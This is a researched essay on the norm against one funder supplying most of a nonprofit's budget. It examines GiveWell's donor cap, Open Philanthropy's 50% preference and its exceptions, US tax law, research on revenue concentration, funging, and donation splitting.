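# The norm against a funder supplying most of an organization's budget

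## What is the norm, and how firmly have funders held to it?

Donation-funded nonprofits often get most of their money from a handful of sources, and sometimes from just one. Some funders and charities hold that no single donor should supply most of an organization's budget, and a few set a specific limit, usually 20% or 50%. They want to protect the organization's independence and limit the damage if it loses a donor. These limits are widely repeated, but it is less clear how closely anyone follows them.

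The best-documented cases come from three connected organizations. GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and recommends those where it expects donations to do the most good. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as a search for promising causes outside GiveWell's usual field, became a separate organization in 2017, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It investigates possible grants and directs other people's money, most of it from Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

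People who discuss the norm often conflate three practices. A charity can limit what it accepts from any one donor, as GiveWell does. A funder can limit its funder share, the fraction of a grantee's yearly budget or income that it supplies. People meant this kind of limit when they said that Open Philanthropy would not go above half. A funder can also decline to fill the whole of a funding gap, which is the money an organization could use well in a period but has not yet raised. (Donors call it "splitting" when a funder commits in advance to a fixed fraction of the gap.) A funder's share of the gap can differ widely from its share of the budget. If a charity with a $1 million budget has already raised $800,000, a funder that gives the remaining $200,000 fills the whole gap but supplies only a fifth of the budget.

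### GiveWell's limits on its own funding

GiveWell doubled its full-time staff in 2013, from 5 to 10, and had to decide who would pay for them. Good Ventures was open to committing significant money if the work could not happen otherwise. But both organizations thought it unwise for GiveWell to rely heavily on Good Ventures, according to GiveWell's September 2013 blog post *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals*, because GiveWell should be able to survive a split and should stay answerable to its many other donors. GiveWell therefore planned to draw up a budget for what it would look like without its relationship to Good Ventures, and to raise about 80% of that amount from other donors. Generalist staff would mostly count toward this core budget, since losing them would hurt GiveWell most. Consultants and other temporary research costs would fall outside it, and Good Ventures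 could pay for those in full.

The staff said they were leaning toward this approach and asked for comments. By October, GiveWell had projected core expenses of about $1.2 million for the year starting in August 2013. It expected $240,000 (20%) of that to come from Good Ventures, plus another $100,000 earmarked for specialized research outside the core.

The 20% figure depended on what was counted. With the earmarked research included, Good Ventures would be paying $340,000 of about $1.3 million, or 26%. GiveWell expected only about $856,000 in core revenue, and the $240,000 was 28% of that. GiveWell also left open the possibility of exceeding the limit. It wrote that if it failed to raise the rest, it might ask Good Ventures for more and accept less independence, or it might slow its hiring. It had about $900,000 in reserves, so it could put off that choice for a while.

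In August 2015, *Change in our Fundraising Policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (Hassenfeld, 2015) announced that GiveWell would change the limit on its requests to Good Ventures to 20% of the costs of its work on top charities and 50% of the costs of the Open Philanthropy Project, as Open Philanthropy was then called. Elie Hassenfeld, who ran GiveWell with Holden Karnofsky, noted that the project had grown from a small part of the budget in 2013 to about half of operating expenses. The new caps therefore allowed Good Ventures to pay about 35% of the total. This is the earliest firm 50% limit on record for these organizations, and it applied only to GiveWell's requests, not to Open Philanthropy's grants to others.

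GiveWell's present rule, the single donor cap, is both wider and simpler. It applies to every donor and no longer to Good Ventures alone. As GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?*, a post of 2024, sets out, any person or entity may cover at most 20% of projected operating expenses in a year. GiveWell does not turn away a larger gift. It moves the part above the limit into its grantmaking, where the money goes to health programs. In GiveWell's *Unrestricted Fund*, the page for donors who want to support the organization itself, operating costs for 2024 come to $21,361,760. Twenty percent of that is about $4.3 million, roughly eighteen times what Good Ventures was to contribute to the core budget in 2013. (The cap works on projected expenses, so the actual ceiling for 2024 will have differed somewhat.)

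The cap has real effects, but it is hard to say how large they are because GiveWell also has a separate rule against holding more than it needs in reserve, and it usually satisfies both by reassigning part of its largest gifts. Under the two policies, it moved more than $140 million from unrestricted donations into grants from 2018 through 2023, over twice what it spent on operations in those years. The clearest sign that the cap affects Open Philanthropy, the donor it first concerned, is in GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (2023), which reports that Open Philanthropy was then contributing 20% of annual operating costs, exactly the maximum. GiveWell added that it had historically had more than enough for operations even without that contribution, which would have made the cap easy to keep.

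The cap also applies to only a small part of the money that passes through GiveWell. According to the same board document, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million in 2022 to GiveWell and the programs it recommends, while all other donors gave about $230 million. One funder therefore supplied about 60% of the total without breaching the cap, because nearly all of that money went to other charities. The same is true of the commitment in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

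### Open Philanthropy's share of its grantees' budgets

Two 2015 posts about Open Philanthropy's grantmaking describe different approaches to funding gaps. In December 2015, when introducing suggestions for individual donors, Open Philanthropy explained that in many cases it found a funding gap it liked and recommended a single grant to fill all of it, which left little for individuals to do. In the other post, on how much money Open Philanthropy should give away, GiveWell warned that concern for other donors' incentives would "often mean declining to fill a full funding gap."

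In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published a blog post with the sentence that people probably remember: "We typically avoid situations in which we provide >50% of an organization's funding." It said that a grantee's funding would otherwise become "fragile". Open Philanthropy (2019) repeated, in a new round of suggestions for donors, that it often filled an entire funding gap by itself. Both statements can be true, because a funder can fill a gap while supplying much less than half of an organization's budget.

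The word "typically" allowed for exceptions, and Open Philanthropy already had one. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that its grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a criminal justice reform group, had made up 54% of the group's income in 2016. He cited the figure as evidence of impact. The Alliance had worked on an Illinois bill that it expected to reduce the prison population by about 3,000 people, and Karnofsky thought this work would probably not have happened without the grant.

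In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years and wrote that it was "now aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget." MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains the calculation. MIRI had conservatively estimated what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and the grant's $1.25 million a year was half of that, which implies an estimate of $2.5 million a year. The money was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use it well and outside support grew enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

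For this grant, half was a conditional target, but the later grants look different. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, in addition to the 2017 grant, and mentions no share of the budget. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $2.58 million a year. For Open Philanthropy to stay at half, MIRI would have needed a yearly budget of at least $5.2 million, more than double the 2017 estimate. That is quite possible, given how fast MIRI was growing, but these figures don't establish the actual share in 2019.

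Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget passed half in 2020. It awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, again based on the committee's judgment, and its page for the grant again listed no target share. Including the roughly $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

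That 60% includes money from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had just become a partner of Open Philanthropy. He was to provide about $1.46 million of the new grant, and Open Philanthropy's main funders were to provide the rest. Without Delo's part, the total falls to $3.65 million a year, almost exactly half of the roughly $7.3 million annual budget that MIRI's percentage implies. This may have been intended, but neither organization mentioned it, and it may well be chance. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and MIRI noted only that other funders had provided the money. The 50% limit may therefore have survived for what the main funders paid, but it no longer applied to the total that Open Philanthropy directed to a grantee.

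### Karnofsky's denial

By 2021 many donors thought of the 50% limit as a rule. In August of that year Rob Wiblin interviewed Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, for 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*). 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, and its largest funder was Open Philanthropy. Wiblin passed on a listener's question about the policy. He remembered a rule of thumb that Open Philanthropy was nervous about providing more than 50% of a nonprofit's revenue, which had left room for ordinary donors to supply the other half.

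Karnofsky accepted the nervousness about supplying most of an organization's budget but rejected a rule against it. He said it had "always just been a nervousness thing," and that he had seen people on the internet turn it into a refusal ever to exceed 50%. Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the money of "a lot of" organizations in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He later added, "We're 95% sometimes." When Wiblin asked whether he was willing in principle to go above half, he said yes.

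He called dependence on one funder unhealthy for both the grantee's freedom and its accountability, and said that Open Philanthropy preferred to avoid it. He also told donors that each dollar they gave to these organizations brought in some extra money from Open Philanthropy, but less than a dollar.

Karnofsky then described a method in which the funder's share varies by field. Open Philanthropy sometimes made "fair-share calculations". It estimated how much money could plausibly support an organization, counting all the funders who shared its concern for the long-term future, and paid in proportion to its own part of that total. Its part had often been closer to two thirds than half, so the method allowed a two-thirds share without any exception. Karnofsky thought its part might fall a good deal as new donors appeared.

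His account deserves more weight than the rumor it corrected, since he was running the organization. But he was speaking in conversation and named no grantees and gave no count, so "a lot" and "sometimes" cannot be turned into figures. In a later case that fits his account, EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds for donors in effective altruism, reported that Open Philanthropy had covered its entire operations budget over the preceding year.

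No known public document commits Open Philanthropy to a binding cap across its grants. The documents show only a cap on GiveWell's own fundraising, a target for particular grants, and a general preference that Open Philanthropy made exceptions to fairly often. Still, a MIRI donor could reasonably have concluded that Open Philanthropy had a fixed limit. In 2015 GiveWell announced a 50% cap on requests for the project that became Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy stated a general preference with the same number in it, and a few months later MIRI told its supporters that a large grant depended on their supplying the other half.

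In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* that it wanted the field "to become less dependent on any single funder, including us," but it gave no percentage. It offered seed money for new funds that several donors could support, and said it would favor funds able to absorb $100 million or more from others. The same month, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new AI safety research organization. It did not mention a limit on Coefficient Giving's share of any grantee's budget. A cap at half would have required Resolution to raise another $160 million elsewhere before it could spend the whole grant.

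## What is a limit meant to protect, and does it work?

In 2013, GiveWell gave reasons for not relying too heavily on Good Ventures that combined four aims: surviving the funder's departure, being free to disagree with the funder, answering to more people, and looking independent to outsiders. These aims should be considered separately because a limit serves each in a different way, and other measures might serve some of them better.

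### Four aims

The argument that a limit helps an organization survive losing a funder is mostly arithmetic. When a funder leaves, the organization must replace the money, spend its savings or cut its work. If the funder supplied a fraction *s* of income, the remaining donors have to raise their giving by *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss. They must give a quarter more after the loss of a 20% funder, twice as much after a 50% funder, and ten times as much after a 90% funder. The required increase grows faster than the funder's share, so a limit helps most by preventing very large shares, and 50% is not a special threshold. GiveWell aimed for about 20% because it hoped to replace that much by fundraising before it had to shrink, which would be a much less realistic hope after losing half its income.

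In extreme cases, a primary funder can close an organization within days. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article on how foundations end funding relationships, describes the closure of Pacific Standard, a magazine that had won two National Magazine Awards in its ten years. The staff learned on August 7 that the primary funder planned to shut the magazine down, and its last day was August 16.

Staff who know that a split with their main funder would cost them their jobs have a reason to avoid one, even if the funder never threatens them. They may soften a conclusion or drop a project before anyone objects. A limit therefore protects their freedom to disagree only if the organization could survive losing the funder. The argument for a limit also rests on the assumption that several funders constrain an organization less than one does. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who study nonprofit finance,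 made the case for autonomy in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, but they called it an open question whether many masters are better than one.

Where the money comes from can matter as much as how much of the budget it covers. The Mission Asset Fund, which offers financial services to immigrants, passed up government money during the pandemic because it served so many undocumented people, according to a 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A cap on each donor's share of the budget would not have addressed that conflict.

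GiveWell argued that needing many donors keeps an organization accountable, because it has to keep persuading them and so its incentives stay close to their interests. This suited GiveWell unusually well, because its mission was to advise large numbers of donors. Most charities serve people other than their donors, and a charity that hands out malaria nets is no more answerable to the families who sleep under them if it has ten thousand donors instead of one. One Acre Fund, which supplies African farmers on credit, took a more direct route to accountability by charging the people it serves, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review also reported. "We want them to be our boss," its managing director said. The farmers' payments rose from 43% of its revenue in 2015 to 65% in 2022.

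As for appearances, GiveWell worried that people would come to see serving Good Ventures as its main purpose, which would put off the other donors it hoped to attract. A published limit helps because it is simple and outsiders can check it. But it persuades them only to the extent that it covers the money they care about, and GiveWell's cap leaves out the much larger sums it directs to other charities.

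### The US public support test

US tax law has its own test for whether a charity depends on too few people. A charity that fails the test, and does not qualify as a public charity on other grounds, generally becomes a private foundation, which is subject to stricter rules. The 50% figure does not follow from this law.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2026) sets out the test in its instructions for charities' yearly returns. Under the version that most concerns donation-funded charities, at least one third of a charity's support over the current year and the four before it must come from government, the general public and other public charities. Gifts from a single person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and the IRS treats a donor and certain relatives and controlled companies as one donor. In an example from Public Counsel's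 *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a charity with $100,000 in total support can count only the first $2,000 of any such donor's gift. The 2% limit does not apply to government money or to grants from charities that are themselves publicly supported, so those can count in full.

Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, half from one private foundation and half from unrelated donors who each give less than $200,000. Only $200,000 of the foundation's $5 million counts as public support, but all of the other $5 million counts, so public support is 52% and the charity easily passes the one-third threshold. If the foundation gives 90% instead, still only $200,000 of its $9 million counts. Adding the other donors' $1 million brings public support to 12%, well short of a third.

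Even that charity might qualify if its public support is at least 10% and it can show that the "facts and circumstances" make it a publicly supported organization. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes this route for a charity with 15% public support, and Public Counsel explains that such a charity must show that it continuously attracts public support. If all the other donors are small, public support equals their share of the total plus 2%, so a foundation could supply up to about 69% of the total before public support fell below one third, and up to 92% before it fell below a tenth.

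These thresholds depend heavily on who the other donors are. If five unrelated foundations each supplied 20% of a charity's budget, all five would satisfy GiveWell's cap, but only 10% of the charity's support would count as public. Yet a charity could pass the test with a single publicly supported charity as its only source of money. A new charity that qualifies at the outset does not have to pass the test in its first five years, and the IRS lets charities exclude some unusually large and unexpected gifts from the calculation. The law may give a charity a good reason to look for small donors, but it is a poor guide to how much one funder should supply.

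### Research on concentrated income

Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits do better with more varied income. Most of this work measures the variety of income types, such as donations, government contracts and fees, not the number of donors. A charity with ten thousand individual donors and no other income therefore counts as highly concentrated, while one funded by a single foundation's grant and a government contract counts as diversified. The results are only indirect evidence about limits on a single funder's share.

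The findings on revenue diversification are also inconsistent. Hung and Hager (2019) combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *The impact of revenue diversification on nonprofit financial health*, and reported in Nonprofit Quarterly that diversification sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The results varied partly because researchers defined financial health differently, from revenue growth to the organization's survival. The more recent *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* used tax returns to follow 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification hurt their finances. Choi, in a dissertation on nonprofits in economic crises, concluded that the effect depends on the services an organization provides and that a uniform policy of diversifying can backfire.

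The finding most often cited against diversification is about very large nonprofits. Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, identified 144 US nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded in or after 1970 and reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, which supplied just over 90% of their money on average. The 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review repeated the analysis and found a dominant type in 269 of 297 large nonprofits. Smaller organizations are somewhat less concentrated. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025), in *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, found that 74% of a random sample of 175 from three fields got at least half of their revenue from one type of source.

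None of this is evidence for relying on one funder. Foster and Fine reported that the leaders they interviewed mostly relied on one type of funding but "did not rely on a single payer." Population Services International, a global health nonprofit, had received over 90% of its money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) when its revenue was about $4 million. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, it still relied mostly on government money, but from several countries and the United Nations. Its history suggests that a small organization can grow despite depending heavily on one funder. But the study included only organizations that had already become large, and others with the same dependence may have closed.

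The first step away from total dependence may matter most. In Ruvinsky's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, William Foster said of a 2009 study by Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater that the first 5 or 10 percent of diversification made the most difference. That study also concerned types of income. If the pattern holds for donors too, going from 100% to 90% dependence would do more good than going from 60% to 50%, and a 50% limit would be in the wrong place.

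On Think Tanks' *When donors leave* (2025) surveyed policy research organizations after the US government cancelled most of USAID's programs, and it measured their dependence on a single donor. About 73% reported little or no impact and 14% reported a severe one. Organizations that relied heavily on one donor reported stronger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Subject matter was a better predictor, with think tanks working on gender, governance, justice, peace and security more likely to suffer. Two problems weaken this evidence against a limit. An organization's largest donor may not have been USAID, so relying on that donor would not have exposed it to the cuts, and think tanks that had closed were unlikely to answer the survey.

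Better data exist, but until recently researchers couldn't use them. US charities list their major donors on a confidential schedule to their tax returns, without identification numbers that would let researchers match the names. *“B” is for “Big Gifts”* (Duquette, Kanter and Karol, 2026), which had one author working at the US Treasury, analyzed these lists for the first time. It mapped which types of donor support which types of charity. The same records could eventually show whether charities that get more than half of their income from one funder close more often than others.

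### Two funders that left

Losing a foundation's support is fairly common. In a survey for the Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Foundation Exits* (2019), 18 of the 26 nonprofits that responded had lost funding because a foundation left or changed its strategy. This isn't a reliable rate, because only about a tenth of those invited responded, and organizations that had lost funding were probably more likely to do so.

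The FTX Future Fund began in early 2022 and collapsed that November, much faster than most foundations close. Its money came from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it was the kind of new donor that Karnofsky had expected to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of giving. When FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. It had supported individuals and new projects as well as established organizations, so no single percentage describes what its grantees lost. Many of them would naturally have turned to Open Philanthropy, but in November it also paused most new commitments in the same fields while it reassessed. FTX's bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money that charities had already received.

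A 50% limit would have done little to protect some of these grantees. An organization with half its money from Open Philanthropy and half from the Future Fund would have complied with the limit and still lost half its income, just when many others were asking Open Philanthropy for help.

Good Ventures' withdrawals, which began in 2024, were slower and more selective. The foundation decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, among other subjects. It had funded much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, including publications on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. The loss is easier to describe by project than as a share of the budget. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026. Some months after the decision, other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding.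 Rethink Priorities probably also lost money for its work on digital sentience (whether computer systems could have experiences). It had replaced some of that money, but without any long-term commitment.

In this case the danger came more from the subject of the research than from the organization's overall dependence on one funder, much as On Think Tanks found after USAID's exit. Rethink Priorities could have kept Good Ventures below half of its total budget and still had whole research programs with no other backer. A limit meant to protect such programs would have to apply to each of them separately. It would also work only if other donors wanted to fund shrimp welfare, and there may not be many.

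### Donors who follow the largest funder

A limit also protects an organization less than it seems to if other donors stop giving when its main funder does. Some donors in effective altruism have said they would hesitate to support an organization that Open Philanthropy had rejected or dropped. They reason that professional grantmakers have spent more time on the question and may know of problems they cannot make public. An organization that complies with a 50% limit could lose 80% of its income if a funder supplying half its budget left and donors supplying another 30% followed.

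An organization can also lose some of its freedom when its donors defer to the same adviser. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued that GiveWell influences so many of a recommended charity's donors that its staff may put pressure on the charity just by asking questions or being open about their evaluations. Limiting each donor's share would not remove that pressure, because the donors would still be following the same advice.

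Hoffman also gave some evidence that donors don't defer completely to GiveWell. In 2013, GiveWell removed the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, from its list of top charities, and the foundation still received millions of dollars from donors whom GiveWell had influenced. This evidence is limited because GiveWell removed the charity over doubts about how much more money it could use. Donors might have reacted much more sharply to doubts about whether its nets worked.

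How far other donors follow should depend on why the funder left. FTX's bankruptcy was no evidence that its grantees were doing poor work, and Good Ventures' departure from whole subjects was weak evidence about the quality of any one organization. The problem is most serious when a funder stops supporting a particular grantee after looking at it closely. Even then, a donor can often ask the funder privately what happened, or learn that it never evaluated the organization. More funds with their own grantmakers would give donors someone else to trust, though setting them up takes money and skilled people. For now, it seems fair to count donors who defer to the funder as partial protection, useful if the funder runs out of money or changes its interests but much less so if it loses confidence in the grantee.

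### Other ways to protect a grantee

A funder can also make its departure less harmful without limiting its share of the budget, most simply by making multi-year grants. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article warned that nonprofits that rely on large gifts may be financially vulnerable without multi-year commitments. A three-year grant gives staff time to find other money and some freedom to do things the funder dislikes, though that freedom shrinks as renewal approaches. The FTX grantees also learned that a funder can keep a promise of future payments only if it still has the money.

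Reserves are safer because the organization already holds the money. If its expenses and other income stay steady, a reserve of *R* months' expenses will cover the loss of a funder who supplied a share *s* of its budget for *R*/*s* months. A one-year reserve lasts five years after losing a 20% funder, two years after losing a 50% funder, and a little over 13 months after losing a 90% funder. A large reserve can therefore partly substitute for a low funder share, and a charity that cannot find new donors may still be able to save. GiveWell (2011) uses both. Under its reserves policy, updated in 2024, GiveWell aims to hold enough unrestricted money, together with a conservative estimate of expected income, to operate for two years. In the policy's simplest example, an organization that spends $30,000 a month and expects no new revenue would need $720,000.

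However, someone has to fund the reserve, and a dominant funder may not want to pay in advance for its grantee's independence. A very large reserve also reduces accountability, because an organization with many years of savings does not need to persuade anyone to fund it. GiveWell has its policy partly because it does not want to build up a large endowment.

An agreed exit grant postpones the expense until the funder and the organization split. In the comments on GiveWell's 2013 post, reader Jonathan Kaufelt proposed that GiveWell negotiate the right to leave Good Ventures after a disagreement and still receive a guaranteed sum for a set number of years. He thought this would allow faster growth while limiting the damage from a breakup. GiveWell replied that it had already discussed this with Good Ventures. It wrote that a sufficiently precise agreement would partly address the danger of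 a split, but would do nothing for accountability to individuals and would cost Good Ventures much more.

The reply is convincing on accountability and cost. If Good Ventures supplied $800,000 of a $1 million budget, paying that amount for one more year and half of it the next would cost $1.2 million, and the money would go to an organization it had just fallen out with. Hoffman suggested a taper of this kind for GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell may have underrated how well the proposal would protect freedom to disagree. An organization that can leave whenever it chooses, with two years of money, is in some ways freer than one that has kept a funder to 50% but would lose half its income at once if the two fell out. The main difficulty would be drafting terms that did not reward the grantee for starting a quarrel. GiveWell needed a broad base of donors for its mission, which an exit grant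 would not have provided, but a research group with no such mission might reasonably prefer the exit grant to a cap.

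## What does a limit do to budgets and to other donors' gifts?

A limit on one funder's share can also limit an organization's spending, because the amount the funder may give depends on what everyone else gives. The size of this effect depends on whether the funder calculates its share from the organization's actual income or from the organization's planned budget.

### How a cap limits income

If a funder may supply at most a fraction *c* of an organization's actual income, and other donors give *D*, then the funder's gift *F* must satisfy *F* ≤ *c*(*F* + *D*). Rearranging gives *F* ≤ *cD*/(1 − *c*), so total income can be at most *D*/(1 − *c*). When the cap is what limits the funder's gift, each additional dollar from other donors lets the funder give another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars. This is an implicit match, even if nobody has announced a matching offer.

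Take an organization that plans to spend $4 million and has raised $1 million from other donors. Under a 50% cap the main funder can add only $1 million. Income stops at $2 million, half of the plan, even if the funder would happily have paid the remaining $3 million. Other caps give these results:

| Cap on actual income | Extra allowed per outside dollar | Highest income with $1 million from others | Outside money needed for the full $4 million |
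|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $1.25 million | $3.2 million |
| 50% | $1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Two thirds | $2 | $3 million | $1.33 million |
| 75% | $3 | $4 million | $1 million |

The multiplier also applies to losses. If the other donors cut their giving by $200,000, a funder at its 50% cap has to cut its own by the same amount, and the organization loses $400,000. A strict cap therefore makes losing the main funder less damaging to the organization, but losing smaller ones more damaging. A funder can avoid this by treating the limit as a preference and making an exception in a bad year.

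If the cap is a share of the planned budget, the funder's maximum gift stays the same whatever other donors give. Half of a $4 million plan is $2 million, so if others give $1 million, income reaches $3 million. The funder then supplies two thirds of actual income while keeping to half of the plan. Each further dollar from other donors adds only one dollar to income, because it doesn't raise the funder's limit. With a 50% cap, every dollar an organization adds to its plan raises the permitted gift by 50 cents, so the funder has to check that the plan is realistic. GiveWell's single donor cap is of this kind, since it applies to projected operating expenses. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI combined the two kinds of cap. It was set at half of a planned budget, but more outside support could raise it.

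Even under a cap on actual income, the implicit match is real only if the funder wants to give more than the cap allows and will raise its gift when others give. If the funder would have filled the gap anyway, it gives less when others give. Suppose it intends to pay the missing $3 million, and a new donor gives $100,000. The funder then gives $2.9 million, and the organization is no better off. In effect, the new donor has given $100,000 to whatever the funder supports next. Donors call this funging, from "fungible".

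Outside donors usually can't tell which case they are in. If there is a 50% chance that a 50% cap is binding and a 25% chance that the funder would have filled the gap, a $1 gift brings in an expected 25 cents extra. Karnofsky's remark that the multiplier was positive but below one-to-one would fit a limit that Open Philanthropy applied only some of the time. Even when the funder truly matches a gift, it takes the money from something else, so the match is worth to the outside donor the difference between what the money does at this organization and what it would have done in the funder's next-best use.

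### Donors who wait for each other

Funging gives donors a reason to hide their plans. In 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* illustrated this with two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she has an incentive to give the charity nothing and support something else. Bob has the same incentive if he learns about Alice, so each does best by keeping quiet and waiting for the other. GiveWell preferred that both be honest and each pay half.

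In a real case GiveWell had just faced, a donor told its staff in confidence that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell used what it knew, it would steer $1 million less to SCI, keeping the total at $6.3 million, and the donor's gift would add nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, midway between those two totals, and the donor agreed. The $1 million gift thus added about $500,000 to SCI's total.

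Other answers besides half are defensible. In the comments, a reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two outcomes by the amount of money behind each. GiveWell expected to direct $3.3 million to SCI and the donor $1 million, so the target would be about $6.53 million, and the donor's gift would have added less than $250,000. Another reader, Michelle Hutchinson, thought that donors with similar values should go further and pool their judgment, with one funding the original charity and the other funding the best alternative they could find together.

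### The 2015 split for Good Ventures

Good Ventures had the same problem with thousands of individual donors, whom it couldn't negotiate with. It could have given anything from nothing to more than $100 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2015. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways of choosing an amount:

- Under funging, Good Ventures would wait until individuals had given and then fill whatever gaps remained. The charities would get all they needed, but individuals would have no reason to support them.
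- Under matching, it would give $1 for every $1 from individuals. That would encourage them, but it would also let them decide how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities.
- Under splitting, it would pay its fixed fraction of the gap whatever others did. An individual's dollar would then add a full dollar, though part of the gap might stay open.

GiveWell chose to split funding gaps between Good Ventures and individual donors, except for the most valuable gaps, which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. Those came to $24.9 million. GiveWell then took half the total of all the gaps that were both good enough for Good Ventures and a good fit for individuals. It recommended the larger of the two figures, about $44.4 million, which implies that the second group of gaps came to nearly $89 million.

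The policy's main purpose was to avoid crowding out other donors. If Good Ventures had filled every gap, GiveWell would have stopped recommending these charities to individuals, who were expected to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps much more later. The policy was poorly suited to protecting a charity's independence, because the 50% limit applied to the charities' combined gap. Good Ventures filled individual gaps in order of priority until the money ran out, so it could fill one charity's gap entirely and leave another's open. Karnofsky later confirmed that keeping many funders for the sake of independence was not part of the reasoning.

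The number was deliberately chosen to be partly arbitrary. Basing it on a forecast of individual giving would have been an indirect form of funging, because Good Ventures would have given less whenever it expected others to give more. An obviously round number made the commitment easier to believe.

S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, had not heard of splitting before but thought it defensible. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), he liked that the large donor moves first and gives the others a definite target. He compared splitting with a simple rule for people who can't communicate, in which each of *n* contributors pays 1/*n* of the cost. He also warned that the damage from funging might take a couple of years to appear, because people need time to notice that their gifts don't matter.

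Ali also described a compromise: Good Ventures would pay half of a funding gap, wait for individuals to give, and then pay half of what was left. If the gap was $10 million and individuals gave $3 million, Good Ventures would pay $5 million at first and $1 million later. Each extra dollar from an individual would add 50 cents to the total.

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the policy in 2016. Good Ventures began to set its gift to the top charities within an overall budget agreed with Open Philanthropy, rather than by the size of the charities' funding gaps.

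### Did splitting leave good work unfunded?

Hoffman, who also criticized GiveWell's influence over its charities, objected that Good Ventures planned to give away around ten billion dollars but was leaving funding gaps at charities its own advisers considered outstanding. He argued that it should fund these charities fully if they were among the best uses of its money, and that otherwise it was unclear why it funded them at all. He also thought a fair share for such a large donor would be more than 80%.

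Karnofsky replied that in 2015 his team thought Good Ventures' last dollar, the one it would spend after all its better options, would do only slightly less good than a dollar given to the top charities. Full funding would therefore have improved the use of Good Ventures' money a little. But it would have sent individuals' money to worse places, and he guessed that this loss was larger. He added that full funding would have been hard to reverse and that the team had had little time to decide.

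A short formula expresses the disagreement. Let the good done by a dollar to a top charity be 1, *w* the value of Good Ventures' last dollar, *v* the value of an individual's dollar if it goes elsewhere, and *f* the fraction of the remaining gap that individuals would fill. For each dollar of that gap, full funding gains 1 − *w* and loses *f*(1 − *v*). Suppose *w* is 0.9 and individuals would fill 80% of the gap. If their money would do half as much good elsewhere, full funding gains 0.1 and loses 0.4, so splitting is clearly better. If it would do 90% as much good elsewhere, the loss falls to 0.08 and full funding is slightly better.

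So a lot depends on what GiveWell's donors would have done next. If they trusted its research, they might have moved to the next charity on its list, and Hoffman would be right. If they were drawn to a few charities with unusually strong evidence, Karnofsky's guess looks better. Karnofsky wrote that his team had a good sense of where most of that money would otherwise have gone, but his judgment that the loss outweighed the gain was still a guess. Other participants complained, reasonably, that a decision about so much money needed more than a guess. By 2016 Karnofsky's team tentatively believed that the last dollar would do *more* good than the top charities. On that view, *w* is greater than 1 and there is no case for full funding, but Hoffman's question about why Good Ventures gave at all becomes more pressing.

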